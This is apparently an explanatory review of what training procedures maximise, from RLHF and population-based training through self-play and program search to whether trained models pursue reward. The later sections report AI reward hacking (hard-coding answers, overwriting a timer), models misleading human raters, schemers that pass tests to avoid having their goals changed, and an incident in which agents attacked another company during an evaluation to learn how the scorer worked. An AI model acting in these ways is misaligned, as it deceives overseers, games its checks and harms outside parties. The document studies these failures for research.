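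The simulated users followed the same rule throughout training, so their average rating was a fixed function of the policy. Training therefore maximised this rating, which rewarded deception. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) shows how much the choice of quantity matters. Training on an imperfect reward taught a model to convince human evaluators even when it was wrong. Training on a reward for correctness made its answers more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell.

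People's stated preferences are also easy to shift. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), the experimenter secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, and the participants didn't notice 91% of the swaps. If judges form part of their preference when asked, a policy that affects how they form it also affects the training data for the next reward model.

A lasting change in the judges can lead training to maximise a quantity that no judge wants maximised. Suppose judges get used to the length of the policy's current answers, x, and always like answers one sentence longer best. A variant of length x′ then scores −(x′ − x − 1)². The slope at x′ = x is always 2, so small steps keep making the answers longer indefinitely. Training therefore maximises length, although every judge would dislike an answer three sentences longer than usual. The score in the training log stays at −1 even as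 the answers grow.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models such cases by letting the reward function change in response to the AI's actions. The same behaviour can then be good by a person's earlier preferences and bad by their later ones, so the trainer has to choose which preferences to count. The paper compares eight ways to define the objective, each of which either can reward unwanted influence on the person or is too cautious to be practical.

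## Population-based training and self-play

The training environment can also contain rival models that are themselves in training. If the trainer scores each model separately, the rivals only affect how high a score a model needs. If the models earn their scores by playing against one another, the rivals can also affect which of two models scores higher.

### Copying the best of several models

Hyperparameters are settings of the training program, such as the learning rate, that gradient steps don't change. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced a way to adjust them during training. Population-based training (PBT) trains several dozen models in parallel, each with its own parameters and hyperparameters. A typical version repeats four steps:

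1. Each model trains for a while with its own hyperparameters.
2. The program measures each model's score Q, such as its accuracy on held-out data.
3. Each model in the bottom fifth copies the parameters and hyperparameters of a random model in the top fifth.
4. The program multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 at random.

In a toy example from Jaderberg and colleagues, two models start at x = y = 0.9 and are scored by Q = 1.2 − (x² + y²). One can train only x and the other only y, so on its own each reaches a Q of about 0.4. When the weaker model copied the better one every four steps and slightly changed its direction of training at random, they reached the maximum of 1.2. Copying produced most of the gain, and the random changes added little.

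PBT also improved results on real tasks.

| Task | Measure | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab (3D mazes and similar tasks) | % of human score | 93 | 106 |
| Four Atari games | % of human score | 147 | 181 |
| Six StarCraft II mini-games | % of human score | 36 | 39 |
| English–German translation | BLEU (overlap with human translations) | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation with GANs | Inception score (image quality) | 6.45 | 6.89 |

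For the games, the baseline was the same number of models that kept their random initial hyperparameters. The translation baseline was harder to beat because experts had already tuned its hyperparameters heavily.

### Why rivals only set the bar

A model keeps its place in the population if its score Q(θ′) is above a cutoff c, which depends on the other models. Its invasion score is therefore Q(θ′) − c. As with a fixed loss, the cutoff is a single number that affects every model in the same way, so the feedback is one-dimensional and monotone, and selection ranks the models by Q.

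This ranking holds for jumps of any size, because a model's score doesn't depend on the other models in the population. It holds even if the training between rounds of copying maximises nothing. In the image experiment, each member of the population was a generator paired with its own discriminator. Their gradient steps weren't guaranteed to make progress, but the copying always favoured pairs with a higher score from a fixed image classifier.

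But PBT as a whole need not raise Q throughout training. The gradient steps usually follow a training loss rather than Q, so Q can fall between rounds of copying. Selection also acts on Q at the time of copying, whereas the trainer wants a high Q at the end.

### Quick gains and lucky scores

A high learning rate often leads to better models in the long run, but it makes the parameters jitter, which lowers the current score. Suppose a model gains 1 point per interval with a high learning rate and 0.2 with a low one, but scores 3 points less while the rate is high. The table compares two copies of a model after different numbers of intervals.

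| Intervals | Change in score with high rate | Change in score with low rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | +0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | +0.4 |
| 4 | +1 | +0.8 |
| 20 | +17 | +4 |

If PBT selects after every interval, it picks the low rate each time, and the score rises by only 4 over 20 intervals. If it selects after every four intervals, it picks the high rate. Keeping the rate high for 19 intervals and then lowering it gives the largest gain, 19.2.

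Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, found this problem on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. PBT lowered the learning rate from the start. Networks trained with its schedules classified 71.7% of test images correctly, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule.

*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) compared population-based training (PBT) with random search on simulated robots. Random search trained 32 models separately and kept the best one as the result. After 50 million steps, PBT did about as well as random search or better on four of five robots. After a billion steps, it was behind on four of the five.

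| Robot | Random search | PBT | Multiple-frequencies PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

PBT sometimes fell behind even when all models had the same fixed hyperparameters. Repeated copying had made the models too similar, so they were all stuck near the same local peak, such as running on one leg in the case of a humanoid.

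Dalibard and Jaderberg, and later Doulazmi and colleagues, changed the selection rule to reward later gains. Dalibard and Jaderberg divided the population into groups and selected some models by how fast a copy improved when trained with another group's hyperparameters. This raised ImageNet accuracy to 76.5%. In the version by Doulazmi and colleagues, shown in the last column of the table, four groups select at intervals of 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. A model in a faster group may completely copy a model from a slower group that is ahead of it. Models in slower groups can copy only parameters from faster groups, so learning rates that bring quick gains can't spread to the slower groups.

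Selection also favours models that score well by luck. If 40 models are equally good and random error in their scores has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest scorer will appear about 22 points better than it is. Jaderberg and colleagues scored their game-playing agents on only ten episodes, and in one version a model copied another only if a statistical test confirmed the difference in their scores. Luck in exploration is more useful than luck in scoring, because a robot that stumbles on a better way of walking can keep it. Doulazmi and colleagues found that spreading such discoveries can improve results even without tuning hyperparameters.

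Noisy scores can even lead selection to favour a model with a lower average score, as this calculation (not from the literature) shows. Suppose 99 models always score 100, while a risky model scores 110 with probability 0.6 and 50 with probability 0.4, for an average of 86. If the risky model scores 110, it ranks in the top fifth, and on average one model from the bottom fifth copies it. If it scores 50, it loses its place. The expected number of risky models after one round is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so risky models tend to spread until they make up about half the population. Averaging more episodes for each score would remove their advantage.

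### Program search with a fixed evaluator

Evolutionary program search applies selection to computer programs. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, released in 2025, language models write modified versions of existing programs. An evaluator runs and scores each new program, and good programs enter a database that supplies examples for later prompts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the evaluator as deterministic code, usually written by the user.

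A program's score doesn't depend on any other program, so the evaluator's score ranks all programs. No gradient steps lower the score between rounds. If the database always keeps the best program found, the highest score can never fall. The database influences which programs the language models write next, but this only changes the supply of variation, as the mutation matrix does in evolution.

Many systems use a more complicated database. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes OpenEvolve, one of AlphaEvolve's successors, which divides its programs into separate "islands" and uses a MAP-Elites archive. This archive is a grid in which each cell holds the highest-scoring program with certain features, such as a certain length. A program competes only with the one in its own cell, so a short program can survive alongside a long one with a higher score. Which programs are kept therefore no longer depends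 only on the evaluator's score, but the best score in each cell can only rise.

Successors have mostly changed how new programs are generated. ShinkaEvolve rejects candidates that are not novel enough, and AgenticEvolve's agent runs its own experiments before submitting a program. Neither change affects the ranking as long as the evaluator stays fixed.

The search maximises the evaluator's score, even where that score is wrong. AlphaEvolve can't modify its evaluator, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that some programs got a high score by returning an unexpected type of data. Experts who used AlphaEvolve spent months working out constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions. Each time a user revises the evaluator, the programs get a new ranking, as outputs do when a trainer refits a reward model.

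Other projects try to leave less room for such tricks. *RadonBench* (2026) lets only four functions of each program change, and a separate evaluator recomputes every solution's score after the program's time runs out. In *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* (2026), which searches for faster ways to calculate particle collisions, the coding agent can edit and test its program but can't change the reference answers, the correctness checks or the objective.

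### When the score comes from playing rivals

In self-play, a model trains by playing a game against itself or recent copies of itself. Let φ(v, w) be the average margin by which model v beats model w. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. If the game is also symmetric, so that both sides have the same options, then

φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v).

Chess satisfies this if each pair of models plays equally often with each colour. A model's average margin against itself is zero, so the invasion score s(v|w) is φ(v, w). Sign antisymmetry then holds automatically, since v beats w exactly when w loses to v. It isn't automatic in a GAN, where a generator can't take the discriminator's place. If a symmetric zero-sum game meets the technical conditions of the ecological theorem, only rock-paper-scissors cycles can prevent a ranking.

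In self-play, the margin against the current model is always zero, however good the model is. The trainer therefore needs matches against older models, or some other test, to tell whether the model is improving.

### A rating difference plus a cyclic part

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that any such game splits into two parts:

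φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w).

The rating f(v) is v's average margin over all models. The cyclic part c is the remainder. It averages zero for each model, so any extra wins against some opponents come with extra losses against others.

The next two tables show a game with only ratings and a game with only a cyclic part. Each entry is the margin by which the challenger beats the current model. In the first game, A, B and C have ratings of 0, 1 and 2 (adding a constant to all the ratings doesn't change the margins).

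| Current model | Challenger A | Challenger B | Challenger C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Training that replaces the current model with any model that beats it moves to higher-rated models until it reaches C, where it stops. If a model plays a mixed population instead, its average margin is its own rating minus the population's average rating, so the rivals again only determine the rating it is compared against.

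| Current model | Challenger A | Challenger B | Challenger C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Here every model has an average margin of zero, and training goes from A to B to C and back to A.

Adding k times the second table to the first gives a game in which B beats A by 1 + k, C beats B by 1 + k, and C beats A by 2 − k. If k = 3, A beats C, so there is a cycle. If k = 1.5, the game has a cyclic part but no cycle, because C still beats A by 0.5 and the models remain in the order of their ratings.

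The ecological formula allows for this because it requires only that φ(v, w) equal ψ(v) − ψ(w) times a positive factor, which can differ between pairs. With k = 1.5, multiplying the rating differences of 1, 1 and 2 by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 0.25 gives the margins of 2.5, 2.5 and 0.5. A game with no cyclic part would need the same factor for every pair, which is a much stricter condition than having a ranking.

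This condition is also rare. Twenty models have 190 pairs, each with an independent margin, and ratings can account for only 19 of those dimensions. The cyclic part has the other 171, by a formula in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024).

Unlike ψ, the rating f can also change when the list of models changes. In rock-paper-scissors, all three strategies are rated zero. If we add a second copy of scissors, rock's average margin rises to 0.25 and paper's falls to −0.25, although no strategy does better or worse against any other than before. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes a rating based on a Nash equilibrium between the models, and adding copies doesn't change this rating.

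### Elo ratings

Chess players and AI researchers usually measure strength with Elo ratings. Apart from a scaling factor, the Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry model used in reward models, with players in place of responses. If the formula is exactly right, the higher-rated player wins more often, so training has a single ranking to move the model up. The slope of the model's winning probability p with respect to its rating is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 in an even match but only 0.01 when the model wins 99% of its games. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a much weaker opponent therefore gives a model almost nothing to learn from. Self-play avoids this by always providing an equal opponent.

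The Elo formula also makes strong assumptions. In a perfect rock-paper-scissors cycle, it gives all three players the same rating and predicts even matches, however one-sided the real ones are. Even without a cycle, Elo can rank the wrong player first, just as a frozen reward model can score the second-best response highest. A trainer who copies the top-rated model would then copy the wrong one. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives an example with three players. The first beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the second beats the third 90% of the time. Elo predicts that the second will beat the first in 54% of their games, but the true figure is 40%.

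Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. If every consistency is positive, the first player beats the second with a probability that depends on

v₁v₂(u₁ − u₂).

This is the ecological formula, with v₁v₂ as the positive factor and u as ψ. In the three-player example, the new ratings put the players in the right order. When the consistencies can't all be made positive, the same pair of numbers generally describes a cycle. Bertrand and colleagues also prove that when describing a game takes several such components, at most one ranks the players and the others are cyclic.

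### How cyclic real games are

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that cycles exist in most games. The proof uses strategies that identify themselves through their early moves, then win or lose on purpose according to a list of which strategy should beat which. In Go, players can exchange at least 1,000 bits of information this way before the result is settled, which allows a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Even noughts and crosses allows 47 strategies with any pattern of wins and losses among them.

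No sensible player would use such strategies, so we can't tell from the proof whether training will run into a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues think most cycles occur at intermediate skill levels. They compare a game to a spinning top whose height is skill and whose width is the variety of styles that beat one another in cycles. At the top, few styles remain and the outcome of a game depends almost entirely on skill.

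To test this, they built about 1,000 players for each of several games by varying the depth and random choices of search programs, including some that tried to lose. The real games had the predicted shape, but it did not appear in games that theorists had designed for study, such as Blotto, in which players divide a budget between battlefields. The sample of players can't represent all possible strategies, but *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) also found a spinning top in chess games between people.

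Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million online chess games and 1.7 million StarCraft games. When they counted only pairs of players with more than 80 games against each other, the main component of the chess results gave a ranking of all players. The StarCraft results looked less like a ranking, even for pairs with more than 200 games.

A simple game with this shape shows why self-play can succeed despite cycles. In this example, which is not from the literature, each model is a point in the plane, and

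φ(v, w) = a(|w|² − |v|²)/2 + v₁w₂ − v₂w₁, with a positive.

The model at the origin beats every other model, but any three models equally spaced on a circle around it form a cycle in which each beats the next, so no ranking of all the models is consistent with who beats whom. Self-play in small steps has the update field (y − ax, −x − ay), which spirals into the origin, so training is ascending and converges to the best model. Self-play that jumps straight to the best response may not converge, because the best response to a model at distance r from the origin is at distance r/a. Each jump halves the distance if a = 2 but doubles it if a = 0.5, in which case training moves away from the best model even though each new model beats the previous one.

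### Training against a whole population

If players trained by self-play lose the ability to beat old opponents, the trainer can keep those opponents in training. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with a player that beat the population on average, always choosing the weakest such player to make the test hard. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, training reached the strongest players in almost all the real games. The critical size depended on the game. A single player was enough in a purely rated game, but no population was large enough in a purely cyclic one.

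AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, used a more elaborate population called a league. As KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) explains, its models regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league, and three kinds of model trained against different opponents:

- Main agents played themselves and all past players.
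- Main exploiters played only the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters played all past players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

After adding a copy of itself to the league, an exploiter could return to its starting point, a model trained on human games, and look for a new weakness. The main agents' training environment therefore kept changing, and no theorem guarantees that any quantity rose throughout. But games against humans outside the league gave good evidence of progress. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

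*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a more systematic method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO starts with one random policy. In each round, it computes a mixture of its existing policies, trains a new policy to beat that mixture, and adds the new policy to the set. The mixture is often a Nash equilibrium of the game between the existing policies.

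Even in cyclic games, PSRO has a quantity that never falls, but it is a property of the whole collection of models rather than of any single model. Suppose PSRO starts with rock in rock-paper-scissors, where a win has a margin of 1. It then adds paper, which beats rock, and then scissors, which beats paper.

| Collection | Best mixture | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | −1 |
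| Rock, paper | One third rock, two thirds paper | −1/3 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third of each | 0 |

The worst-case margin of the best mixture can't fall when the collection grows, because the mixture can always leave out a new policy. Balduzzi and colleagues prove more generally that enlarging a collection never makes it do worse against any other collection, provided each side plays its best mixture. The newest policy isn't necessarily better than the older ones, and a trainer who deployed only scissors would again have a worst-case margin of −1.

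Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with three versions of PSRO on two highly cyclic games, including Blotto. The final model from self-play did worse than the collections of models from PSRO. The best version of PSRO trained each useful policy against the opponents that it already beat or tied with. This made the policies more diverse, whereas training them against the opponents that beat them would have made them more alike.

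### Selection for novelty

In novelty search, selection favours models whose behaviour is new, whether or not it is useful. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) defines a model's score as the average distance between its behaviour and the k most similar behaviours found so far. For a robot in a maze, the behaviour might be the place where it stops. The program compares each robot's behaviour with those of the current population, and often with an archive of earlier behaviours.

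Adding a behaviour to the archive lowers the score of similar behaviours. For example, if robots stop at points along a corridor and k = 1, each robot's score is its distance from the nearest point in the archive. When the archive contains only point 3, a robot that stops at 7 scores 4 and one that stops at 3 scores 0. When it contains only point 7, the scores are reversed. Each robot outscores the other when the other's stopping point is in the archive, so sign antisymmetry fails and no function ranks the robots. Balduzzi and colleagues also note that novelty search can't be reduced to a fixed objective.

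If the archive never discards anything, however, the distance from any behaviour to its nearest neighbour in the archive never grows. Coverage of the possible behaviours is then an ascent function for the archive, much as the worst-case margin is for PSRO. *BR-NS* (2021) cites evidence that the archive eventually covers a bounded space of behaviours evenly. In an unbounded space, the search can always find new but useless behaviours, and *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones* warns that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains. Without an archive, the search can also return to behaviours it has tried and abandoned.

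### Language models that play or set their own tasks

Language models can also learn through self-play, as in *SPIRAL* (2025), where a model plays two-player zero-sum language games against itself without human examples of good play. Several kinds of model improved at the games and on separate reasoning benchmarks. Self-play kept improving the models, while training against a fixed opponent failed.

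The benchmark results matter because a model's score on a fixed set of questions doesn't depend on its current opponent, so a lasting rise is good evidence that training did more than cycle. But self-play doesn't directly maximise the benchmark score, and a model could get better at reasoning while its game strategies still cycled. To check the strategies, a trainer would have to play checkpoints from different stages of the run against one another.

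Two other methods from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, have language models write their own training problems. The problem writer gets the highest reward for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time, so the problems change as the solver improves. As with prompts picked by their success rate, the solver's average reward can't be used to rank models, because each of two models can do better on the other's problems. Both methods still improved scores on fixed mathematics tests.

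Absolute Zero and R-Zero differ in where the right answers come from. Absolute Zero runs code to check its answers, so the solver can't change what counts as correct. R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as the right one. A solver that gave the same wrong answer every time would receive full reward, and its reward could rise while its accuracy fell. Only a test with independent answers would reveal this.

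## What a maximised training quantity says about the trained system

Suppose a language model trains on programming tasks and earns a reward of 1 whenever its program passes the tests. People may say afterwards that the model maximises its pass rate, and they could mean any of three things:

- Training climbs the pass rate, so later versions of the model pass more often than earlier ones.
- The finished model passes about as often as any such model could.
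- The model pursues passing. It picks actions that it expects to lead to a pass, and would keep doing so in situations unlike those in training.

An optimisation principle implies that training increases the quantity being maximised, as long as the steps are small enough. To conclude that the finished model is near the maximum, we also need to know that training converged and didn't stop at a much lower local maximum. We can't infer what the model pursues from an optimisation principle.

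### Behaviour that training never tries

Reinforcement learning can miss the maximum even when there are no lower peaks to get stuck on, because a policy learns only from what it tries. Suppose a trick would raise the reward, but the policy tries it in only one episode in a billion. In a run of 10 million episodes, there is about a 1% chance that the trick appears. The exact gradient of the expected return points very slightly towards the trick, but a run with no example of the trick doesn't push the policy in that direction. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) thought that, for this reason, many language models of the time finished training without some kinds of cheating that the reward favoured.

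Turner (2022) makes the same point in *Reward is not the optimization target* about proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy. One such proof is for value iteration, a method that keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the far side of the world carried a huge reward, value iteration would eventually send the agent there. The proof works because the method updates every state. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so Turner argues that we can learn nothing about real agents from these proofs.

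### Organisms as maximising agents

Biologists have argued for decades about whether organisms shaped by natural selection pursue what selection favours. As Birch notes in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, population geneticists tend to distrust the idea that selection maximises fitness, while many other biologists assume that organisms behave as if they were trying to maximise theirs. Alan Grafen calls this assumption the "individual as maximising agent" analogy. It lets biologists predict a beetle's behaviour without assuming that the beetle reasons. They work out what a rational agent in its place would do to maximise its fitness, or its inclusive fitness, which also counts effects on relatives.

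Birch's *Fitness maximization* separates four claims that people conflate. The first two are that selection raises a population's average fitness and that stable endpoints maximise it. The other two are that selection leads towards individual organisms with the best available traits and that stable endpoints consist of such organisms. None of the four implies any of the others.

Sickle-cell anaemia shows that selection can maximise a population's average fitness while most individuals lack the fittest combination of genes. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do best, because it protects them from malaria, while people with two copies have a severe disease. If fitness is 1 with one copy, 0.9 with none and 0.2 with two, and people mate at random, average fitness peaks when one in nine copies of the gene is the sickle-cell version, and selection keeps it there.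 Only about 20% of people then have exactly one sickle-cell copy, because those who do can't reliably pass that combination on to their children.

Grafen tried to justify the analogy by proving links between changes in gene frequencies and an optimisation problem in which each individual picks from a set of options. According to one link, if individuals perform unequally well at the problem, the change in each gene's frequency equals the gene's covariance with performance, so genes that are more common in the better performers spread. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, accept the links but deny that they justify the analogy. The links hold even in the sickle-cell case, where most individuals stay below the optimum indefinitely, and they hold however few options development allows. If assuming maximisation works well in the field, they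 say, that success justifies the assumption, rather than the links.

Defenders have largely come to accept the same position. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that a fully general proof faces technical difficulties and argue that social biology would be almost impossible without the approximation. Gardner (2019), replying to Okasha, argues that scientific concepts are justified by their usefulness, and that the idea of an agent is useful because it suggests testable hypotheses. Birch agrees that optimality models can generate hypotheses without a universal law of maximisation. *The inclusive fitness controversy* distinguishes treating good design as the thing to explain, which is a choice of method, from expecting organisms to be near their optimum, which is a claim about nature and needs evidence.

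Okasha's 2018 book distinguishes treating the evolved organism as an agent from treating natural selection itself as one, and a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews stresses that one can be justified without the other. Similarly, a machine learning setup can maximise a quantity that the trained model isn't trying to maximise. With large groups and right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO climbs the average of arcsin √p, but it would be unreasonable to infer that the resulting model is trying to raise that average.

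### Goals that training can't tell apart

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Evan Hubinger et al., 2019) calls the quantity that training optimises the base objective. The trained model may itself search for options that do well on an objective of its own, which the paper calls the mesa-objective. The two can differ because training acts on behaviour, and different objectives can produce the same behaviour. Hubinger and his co-authors worried most about deception, in which a model whose mesa-objective differs from the base objective, and which understands that it is in training, could behave as training favours to keep training from changing its objective.

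A simpler failure involves no deception. In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents still jumped over obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but doesn't pursue the intended goal.

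An optimisation principle can't be used to predict which of two policies training will produce if both score equally. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, an agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs right have exactly the same expected return J. Which one training produces depends on something else, such as which behaviour the network learns more easily. Putting the coin elsewhere in 1% of training levels would break the tie, but the agent that runs right would lose at most 1% of its return, so training would push it only weakly towards seeking coins.

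### Whether policies come to pursue reward

Turner argues that reward usually won't become the trained system's goal, even though reward correlates perfectly with itself. Turner defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. In one example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and those are about rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but no earlier press has strengthened thoughts about it, and a robot that cares about clean rooms has a reason not to become one that cares about the button.

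Turner also rejects the argument that because training selects for reward, it must produce reward optimisers. If the agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward. Evolution selected for inclusive fitness, but people don't spend their lives maximising it.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments on Turner's essay that a policy that chooses actions it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour it over time. Limited exploration would protect the task-focused policy only if reward and task completion agreed perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden added that they rarely do, because when people rate the answers, a model can almost always do slightly better by working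 out what the rater will like. Christiano also thought the comparison with people was weak evidence, because much goes on in a human brain besides a search for high reward.

Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, defended the milder claim that a trained agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. The first few rewarded experiences may leave it wanting the task, the reward or both. If it becomes capable while it mostly wants the task, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Another commenter replied that an agent able to foresee how an update would change it could also foresee the reward, and would pursue it. Turner answered that people learned to avoid habit-forming vices long before anyone knew about the brain's reward circuits.

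Christiano seems right that if the reward is flawed, training pushes a policy away from doing only the intended task, because such a policy gets less reward than it could. But training doesn't necessarily push the policy towards caring about reward.

### Several motives with the same score

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 programming tasks. In 30 of them, faulty tests reject correct programs but accept a program that just prints the expected output. The table compares four models, all able to solve every task.

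| What the model does or pursues | Tasks passed in training | If it could secretly edit its own score |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes correct programs | 970 | Leaves it alone |
| Writes correct programs, but prints the expected output when tests are faulty | 1,000 | Leaves it alone |
| Pursues reward | 1,000 | Edits it |
| Pursues power in the long run | 1,000 | Edits it only if that helps it gain power |

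Training works against the first model, the one the trainer wanted, and cannot distinguish among the other three. Mallen and Shlegeris reach this conclusion in general terms. They treat a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning computations that influence its actions, and ask how far each pattern's actions cause training to give that pattern more influence. Three kinds of model do best by this measure. A fitness-seeker's goal is reward, or something else closely tied to being selected. A schemer's goal is something that being selected would help it get later, such as power. A kludge has a bundle of narrower habits and aims that together earn maximum reward.

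Which of these candidates training produces depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call priors, a term borrowed from Bayesian statistics, where a conclusion depends on the starting probabilities as well as the new evidence. A single aim that works everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways to seek fitness, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to reason from its distant goal to the current task each time, which takes computation, and the goal may weaken if the schemer only seeks reward in training. Habits are faster than either, but fail in new situations. Nobody has measured how much any of these factors counts, so the model is more useful for listing the candidates than for predicting which one training will produce.

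Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) divides the first group further. One model might want reward for the whole episode, another might want each action to earn the largest return from that point on, and a third might want to be the version that the developers deploy. If reward comes only at the end of an episode and isn't discounted, every action has the same return as the episode, so training can't separate the first two. Clipping can separate them, because it limits the credit for each action separately.

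Developers also test models, discard some and change the training of others, so the reward only partly determines which model survives. A model that openly seeks reward may fail at this stage. Redwood Research describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training inside a sealed-off system. A model that seeks immediate reward should set its reward to the maximum, while one that seeks deployment should decline. If the developers then train against bad results, they may get a model that has learned to treat such offers as false, or one that seeks deployment and so passes. The tests then change in response to the models, as a retrained reward model does, and the process as a whole may not favour the quantity that the training run increases.

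Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, names an important omission: models may change their aims by reflecting on them, or pick up aims from one another during use, much as culture strongly shapes human motives. If so, even a perfect account of training would not be enough to predict what a deployed model pursues.

### Models that think about their scores

By 2025 language models often cheated on programming tasks, for instance by writing the expected answers into a program. Many readers thought this refuted Turner, who replied in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. Turner distinguishes finding an unintended way to satisfy the specification, which models often do, from acting on the reward signal for its own sake. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers tried to lead Claude step by step towards rewriting its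 own reward function. According to Turner, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

That is good evidence against a strong general drive to tamper with rewards in that model. It's weaker evidence about models that pursue reward by ordinary means, and Turner acknowledges that there is no reliable test for those. When a model writes "to get a higher reward, I should do X", the first phrase may just mean "to do well". Turner has also withdrawn one of the 2022 arguments. The robot with the button began training with no information about rewards, but a language model's pretraining data includes text about them, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the start.

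Some commenters thought the line between the two kinds of cheating was too sharp. One pointed to a model that was told to minimise a function's running time and overwrote the timer to show zero. Another thought that models such as OpenAI's o3 wanted to "solve the task", in a sense closer to the reward than to the user's intent, and sometimes did so in strange ways that training had never rewarded. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* also describes a shift from models that stumble on a cheat to models that reason about how they are being evaluated and plan one.

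The most detailed evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It examines an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. They already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them.

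A habit of producing right answers can't explain this, because the agents organised long and elaborate work around passing the scorer. But the incident doesn't show that they were reward optimisers in Turner's sense. Many were mistakenly given tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so they never had to choose between completing the task and getting the reward. Some ran experiments that put their own task at risk to gain information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own reward would have had little reason to do this unless it thought its attempt had already failed, as some did. METR also had to rely on other AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the records, so its account of the original agents' motives is less certain than its account of what they did.

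### Goals without an overall maximand

A model can also pursue a goal when nothing guarantees that any quantity rises throughout its training, as in AlphaStar's league. Each league game had a winner, and training strengthened whatever led to wins against a wide range of opponents. A habit that worked against only one opponent would have lost games against the rest. By assuming that AlphaStar plays to win, we can therefore predict its moves well, even when it faces people it has never played before.

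Training can even cycle while every model in the cycle pursues the same goal. If model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors, no function can rank the three consistently with those results, yet all three may be trying to win every game. This is possible because a goal describes how one model chooses its actions, not how it compares with other models.

### Best in the surroundings it has made

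When training without an overall maximand does settle down, the finished model may still be a maximiser in a weaker sense. Like an endpoint of evolution, it can be the best type in its own surroundings. For a converged model θ*, the condition is

J(θ*; E(θ*)) ≥ J(θ′; E(θ*)) for every variant θ′.

In words, no variant of the model scores better than the model itself against its final opponents or its final reward model. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* interprets fitness maximisation in biology similarly, to mean that no mutant spreads better than a stable type in a population of that type.

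Anyone who knows the final reward model can use this condition to predict the policy's outputs, but the prediction holds only while the environment stays the same. Gyllenberg and colleagues warn that such predictions are of little use for judging how a new fishing regime or global warming will affect a species, because these change the environment on which the predictions are based. A trainer who replaces the reward model or adds new opponents has the same problem.
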